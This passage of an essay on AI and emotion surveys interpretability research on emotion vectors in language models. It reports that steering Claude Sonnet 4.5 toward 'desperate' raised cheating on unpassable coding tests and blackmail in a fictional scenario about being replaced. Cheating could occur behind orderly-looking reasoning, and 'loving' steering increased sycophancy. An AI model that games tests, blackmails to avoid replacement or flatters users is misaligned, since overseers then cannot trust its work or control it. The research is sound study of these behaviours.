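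The survey also recommends that designers be able to suspend or disable an emotional module when its responses exceed safety limits. They could do this if emotion is a separate module, but if Pessoa is right that a sophisticated machine must have emotion in all its parts, they would have to switch off the whole machine. The disturbances Sloman describes would be no easier to disable, since they come from parts the machine needs for other purposes. Engineers who want to be able to disable emotion therefore have a practical reason to hope McCarthy was right.

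Li and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1-Zero may appear to feel satisfaction or excitement about its own reasoning, which would be a possible example of emotion appearing unplanned. The model learned to reason mostly by trial and error, and it had "eureka moments" that its developers had not anticipated. The evidence is thin, because the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often express excitement when they solve a problem. Language models learn emotion concepts from text, so it could have learned to express excitement whether or not anything inside it worked like excitement.

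## What has been found inside language models

Researchers can test whether anything inside a language model works like an emotion by recording its internal activity while it reads and writes, then altering that activity to see what changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most extensive study of this kind in April 2026. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether they affected what the model did.

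### How to find an emotion vector

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The main character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not use the word itself or a direct synonym, so the emotion had to come across through what the character did, said and noticed. If the stories about fear had used the word "afraid", the researchers might have found only the model's representation of that word.

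They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the lists for all the stories about it and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to an emotion concept.

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (6, 3) for stories about fear, (2, 7) for joy and (4, 2) for grief. The overall average is (4, 4), and subtracting it from the fear average gives the fear vector, (2, −1). To score a new passage for fear, researchers multiply its two numbers by 2 and −1 and add the results. A passage with activity (7, 3) scores 11, while one with activity (3, 7) scores −1. Researchers can also "steer" the model by adding or subtracting some multiple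 of (2, −1) from its activity as it works.

The real vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main patterns in it, and removed those patterns from the vectors.

This method would produce 171 vectors from almost any model, so the evidence that they represent emotions depends largely on further checks. When the model read a large collection of other documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrated its emotion. The researchers also calculated which words each vector would directly make the model more likely to write, and these suited the emotions. The "desperate" vector, for example, favoured "urgent" and "bankrupt". The most convincing check used prompts in which a user says how much Tylenol (paracetamol) they have taken for back pain, with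 only the amount varying. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Since only the number changed, the vectors must have reflected what such a dose would mean for the user.

Similar emotions had similar vectors. The direction in which the vectors differed most ran roughly from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones, and the next ran from quiet emotions to intense ones. For 45 of the emotions, positions along these directions correlated with people's ratings from an earlier study, at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity (arousal), where 1 would be a perfect match. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, since a much simpler program that represents word meanings might show the same pattern. The match suggests that the vectors capture what people mean by emotion words, but it is not evidence that the model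 has emotions.

### What the model prefers

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which rank chess players by their results against each other. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

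Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high Elo scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, the model would choose a steered activity over one it had previously ranked equally about 77 per cent of the time after "blissful" steering and about 15 per cent of the time after "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted the model's preferences also tended to shift them most.

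Steering could have changed the model's choices by changing what it took the activity to be, much as the word "delicious" on a menu can change what a diner orders. The model also only stated its choices and did not have to act on them. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly, so consistent rankings of the kind reported in *Utility Engineering* may do little to motivate a model. Experiments that give the model a task and observe what it does are more informative.

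### Cheating, blackmail and flattery

One set of experiments gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. The test lists all contained evenly spaced numbers, so the model could pass by using a formula that would give wrong answers for other lists. In a transcript where it did this, the "desperate" vector became more active as attempts failed, peaked around the decision to use the formula, and fell after the tests passed.

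Across seven such tasks, steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent at a strength of −0.1 to about 70 per cent at +0.1. (A strength of 0.1 means the added vector is a tenth as long as the model's typical activity at that layer.) Increasing the strength of the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65 per cent to about 10.

In another experiment, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that a new AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the situation as a test. The table gives the rates of blackmail in this scenario and of cheating on the list-adding task, with steering at a strength of 0.05.

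| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

These effects are large and differ between emotions in ways that make sense. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the results do not depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant. Moderate anger made blackmail more common, but with strong anger the model told the entire company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. One would not expect this pattern if any disturbance of the model's activity had the same effect.

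The state did not always show in what the model wrote. When the researchers steered towards "desperate", the model could cheat while its written reasoning stayed orderly. When they steered away from "calm", its reasoning included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

Steering towards "calm" did not always improve the model's behaviour. Like steering towards "happy" or "loving", it made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Steering away from these emotions made the model harsher. When one user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people, but when steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift.

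### What later training changed

Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant. They recorded the model's activity just before it answered emotionally difficult questions and ordinary ones. Post-training made vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active, and vectors such as "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The changes were very similar for both kinds of question (correlation 0.90).

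The answers changed too. When a user asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the earlier model said that it would accept the decision and had no strong sense of self-preservation. The finished model said that if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The researchers suggest that training the assistant to avoid both gushing and hostility may have made its character more subdued, in which case the gloominess was probably a side-effect. But they used the same vectors for both versions, so they could not tell how much the vectors themselves had changed.

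### What the vectors track

The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant at the current point in the text. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's panicked email about his affair, and again when it planned its next step as Alex. The model has separate vectors for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but the researchers found none specific to the assistant.

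The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters openly expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. It chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little to do with emotion, so they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

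The model might not need a lasting state to behave consistently. Its attention mechanism gives it access to earlier text, from which it can infer again at each step that the assistant was upset. Sofroniew and colleagues have not found anything in Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to a mood, though they accept that their methods could have missed a persistent state.

They also say that their results do not show that the model feels anything. They use *functional emotions* to mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people, which the model produces through its representations of emotion concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical critique, similarly says the strongest evidence concerns "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

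By the definition used here, the model's state during the programming task could reasonably be called a functional emotion. It was a short-lived response to events that mattered for the task, and the steering experiments suggest that such a state changes what the model is ready to do. They provide less evidence about whether it redirects the model's attention or interrupts anything, as Simon's theory requires. The case for a functional emotion is much weaker when the same vector becomes active because the model is reading about a desperate character in a novel, since nothing that matters to the model's own task has happened.

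### Circuits and replications

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already traced the parts of a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, that produce emotional expression. They gave the model 480 descriptions of everyday events and told it to respond to each with one of six emotions. They ranked its artificial neurons by how strongly each pushed the model's activity towards the emotion. They also tested its attention heads, which carry information between tokens, by switching them off one at a time.

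Only a few of these parts mattered much. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the internal signs of the emotion, and switching off as many as 128 had little further effect. Switching off neurons at random had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues combined the important parts into an "emotion circuit" for each emotion. When they boosted the circuit, without telling the model to show any emotion, 99.65 per cent of its responses had the intended tone, compared with 91.22 per cent when they added an emotion vector.

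The method worked less well in a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, where adding a vector produced happiness or surprise more than 92 per cent of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues think the model's safety training caused the low rates. Their experiments measured the tone of replies, as judged by another language model. A circuit that makes a model reply angrily to good news is more like the mechanism that controlled Kismet's facial expressions than like a state that guides decisions.

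*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that had been pretrained but not post-trained, to repeat the first part of Anthropic's study. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones. The correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for arousal.

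Hollowell counts only the result for pleasantness as replicated. The arousal pattern appeared only in later layers and with all 171 emotions. With random selections of 27, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. Some of the structure was present before the model processed any context. In its fixed representations of individual tokens, the correlation was 0.48 for pleasantness but only 0.18 for arousal. This supports Sofroniew and colleagues' view that much of the pattern comes from the meanings of words.

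The vectors were also less precise than well-chosen examples suggest. In more than half of cases, the token that a vector responded to most strongly was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". Sometimes it was the digit in a label that had replaced somebody's name. The surrounding passages usually had the right emotional content, so the vectors seem to detect emotional passages well but are poor at locating the emotion within them.

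### Whose categories?

The studies began with human emotion words, so they had little chance of finding anything else. Hollowell points out that the words, stories and human ratings are all in English and reflect one culture's way of dividing up emotions. Psychologists also disagree about whether pleasantness and arousal adequately describe even human emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues, who started with 171 emotion words, acknowledge that the same method could extract many other concepts from the model, including ones that hardly apply to it, such as physical soreness.

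The steering experiments partly answer this objection, because a "drizzle" vector would presumably not have raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent. But they do not show that "desperate" is the best description of what the vector represents. The vector also became active in a programming session when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. "Running out of time or resources" would describe that case at least as well. A model could have important states for which no human language has a word, and a search that starts with emotion words would miss or mislabel them.

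So there is good evidence that these directions in the model's activity affect its behaviour, but weaker evidence that human emotion categories are the natural way to divide them.

### Emotion by imitation

Sloman expected emotional states to emerge from interactions between an intelligent robot's parts, and Breazeal's team designed Kismet's emotions one by one. Claude's emotion vectors seem to have come instead from learning to predict human writing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, explains why prediction might produce them. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the customer's anger will predict the message better. In post-training, the model learns to play an assistant. Developers cannot specify how the assistant should behave in every situation,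 so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

The evidence fits this account fairly well. Hollowell found the pleasantness pattern in a model that had not been trained as an assistant. In Sonnet 4.5, the pattern of active vectors was similar before and after post-training, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for difficult ones. The model also uses the same vectors for the assistant, the user and fictional characters, as we would expect if it had learned them from text about many different people.

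Finding emotion vectors in Claude is poor evidence that intelligence brings emotion with it, because a language model trained on the writings of intelligent beings without emotions would presumably have no "desperate" vector, however capable it became. Sofroniew and colleagues expect language models to represent hunger and fatigue as well, but this would not show that an intelligent machine has to eat or sleep. The by-product argument does not depend on imitation, since Sloman's rescue robot would keep returning to the voice behind the wall even if nobody had ever described distress to it.

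A state that a model learned by imitation could still become useful to it. Hollowell describes a 2026 study by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, who used reward to derive what they call a "functional welfare axis" inside language models. This axis closely matched the pleasantness axis of emotion vectors (an R² of 0.948, where 1 is a perfect fit). It was partly present before any reinforcement learning, so the training seems to have used the axis rather than created it. If this result holds up, a model can learn from stories to distinguish things going well from things going badly, and that distinction can later serve as something like a value function.

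### What the models of 2026 show

The leading language models of 2026 can write software, solve difficult mathematical problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. As far as is publicly known, their developers did not build an emotion module into them. These models have a much stronger claim to general intelligence if the standard is the range of problems they can solve than if it is how efficiently they learn new skills, which Chollet prefers.

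Even if language models fall somewhat short of general intelligence, their record is strong evidence against the view that engineers must design emotion into a machine before it can be capable in many fields. It is weaker evidence against the requirement claim, that any workable general intelligence needs emotion, because defenders of that claim can reply that language models acquired functional emotions from human text without anyone planning it. Anthropic's results make this reply worth taking seriously, so Claude is no longer a clear example of a capable system with nothing like emotion inside it.

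But the reply shows only that the states are present, not that the model's abilities depend on them. Someone who learns chess from grandmasters' memoirs may pick up their superstitions along with their openings. The superstitions might affect his behavior, perhaps by making him refuse to sit at a particular table, without improving his chess.

Anthropic's experiments do not settle which of these the vectors resemble. Desperation made the model more likely to cheat, but the tasks could not be completed honestly, so the results cannot show whether desperation would help or hinder the model on a problem it could solve. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. They altered emotion inside models and found that certain emotions improved the models' abilities, although strengthening an emotion did not always strengthen its effect. This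 is evidence that such states can be useful, but not that they are necessary, because the models could already reason before they were altered.

Emotional language can also make models perform worse. *TEMPER* (2026) reworded mathematical problems as an upset or excited person might, without changing the mathematics. This reduced accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points across three benchmarks and eighteen models. The experiment altered the questions, not the models' internal states, so the extra words may simply have been distracting.

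### Taking the emotion out

A more direct test would suppress the emotion representations and measure the effect on general ability. Researchers could remove the part of the model's activity that lies along any of the emotion vectors, at every layer, while the model works on a wide range of tasks. Removing any activity might do some harm, so they would also need to compare the results with those from removing an equal amount of unrelated activity instead.

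The table uses invented figures to show how the results could distinguish between the two possibilities. In this example, a model normally scores 80 per cent on each of three tests.

| Test | Unrelated activity removed | Emotion removed, if general ability does not depend on it | Emotion removed, if general ability depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a character's emotion | 78% | 40% | 40% |
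| Short algebra problems | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| A week-long programming project | 78% | 78% | 30% |

The score for naming emotions falls in both cases, because a model needs some representation of emotions to answer questions about them. It doesn't need to have emotions to do this, just as a nurse can recognize that a patient is frightened without being frightened herself. The programming project would be the most informative test. Simon's argument is about setting priorities when time is limited, and a value function helps most when the final result is far off, so either role should matter more in a long project than in a short algebra problem.

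Researchers would have to suppress the states themselves, not just their expression. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion may only teach it to conceal its internal states, and the "desperate" model's writing was orderly even when it cheated.

Several teams have done parts of this. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) switched off features that models use to identify emotions in text. In Gemma 2 9B, switching them off in the final layers changed around 80 per cent of previously correct answers. This corresponds to the top row of the table, where both views predict a fall.

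*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to the one needed. It compared removing activity along eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models with removing activity along random directions, scaled so that both changes were the same size. When the models classified tweets as positive or negative, removing activity along the emotion directions lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than the random removal did, and the larger model's by 1.10 points more. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, too small to rule out chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

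The losses were surprisingly small, since judging whether a tweet is positive seems much closer to emotion than algebra is. But matching the size of the two changes can leave some of the emotional activity in place, and the models may also store information about sentiment in other directions. Khan and colleagues say their results do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism". Neither they nor Shu and colleagues measured the effect on general ability, and Wang and colleagues judged their removals by the effect on emotion. These experiments therefore leave open whether general machine intelligence needs emotions.

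A full test would also be hard to interpret. If general ability did not fall, the emotion might still be present in a form the vectors do not capture, such as combinations of several directions. If it did fall, the reason might be that the pleasantness axis also encodes the model's estimate of whether its work is going well, which Sloman would not call an emotion.

Engineers could then keep the emotion representations suppressed, train the model further, and see whether it recovered its abilities, which surgeons could never do with patients like Elliot. If it did recover, they could search its activity for what had replaced the suppressed representations. A new state that rose with each failure and made the model more willing to cut corners would suggest that the model had rebuilt something like desperation. A running estimate of its chances of success, with none of those effects, would be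 good evidence that something other than an emotion can serve the same function.
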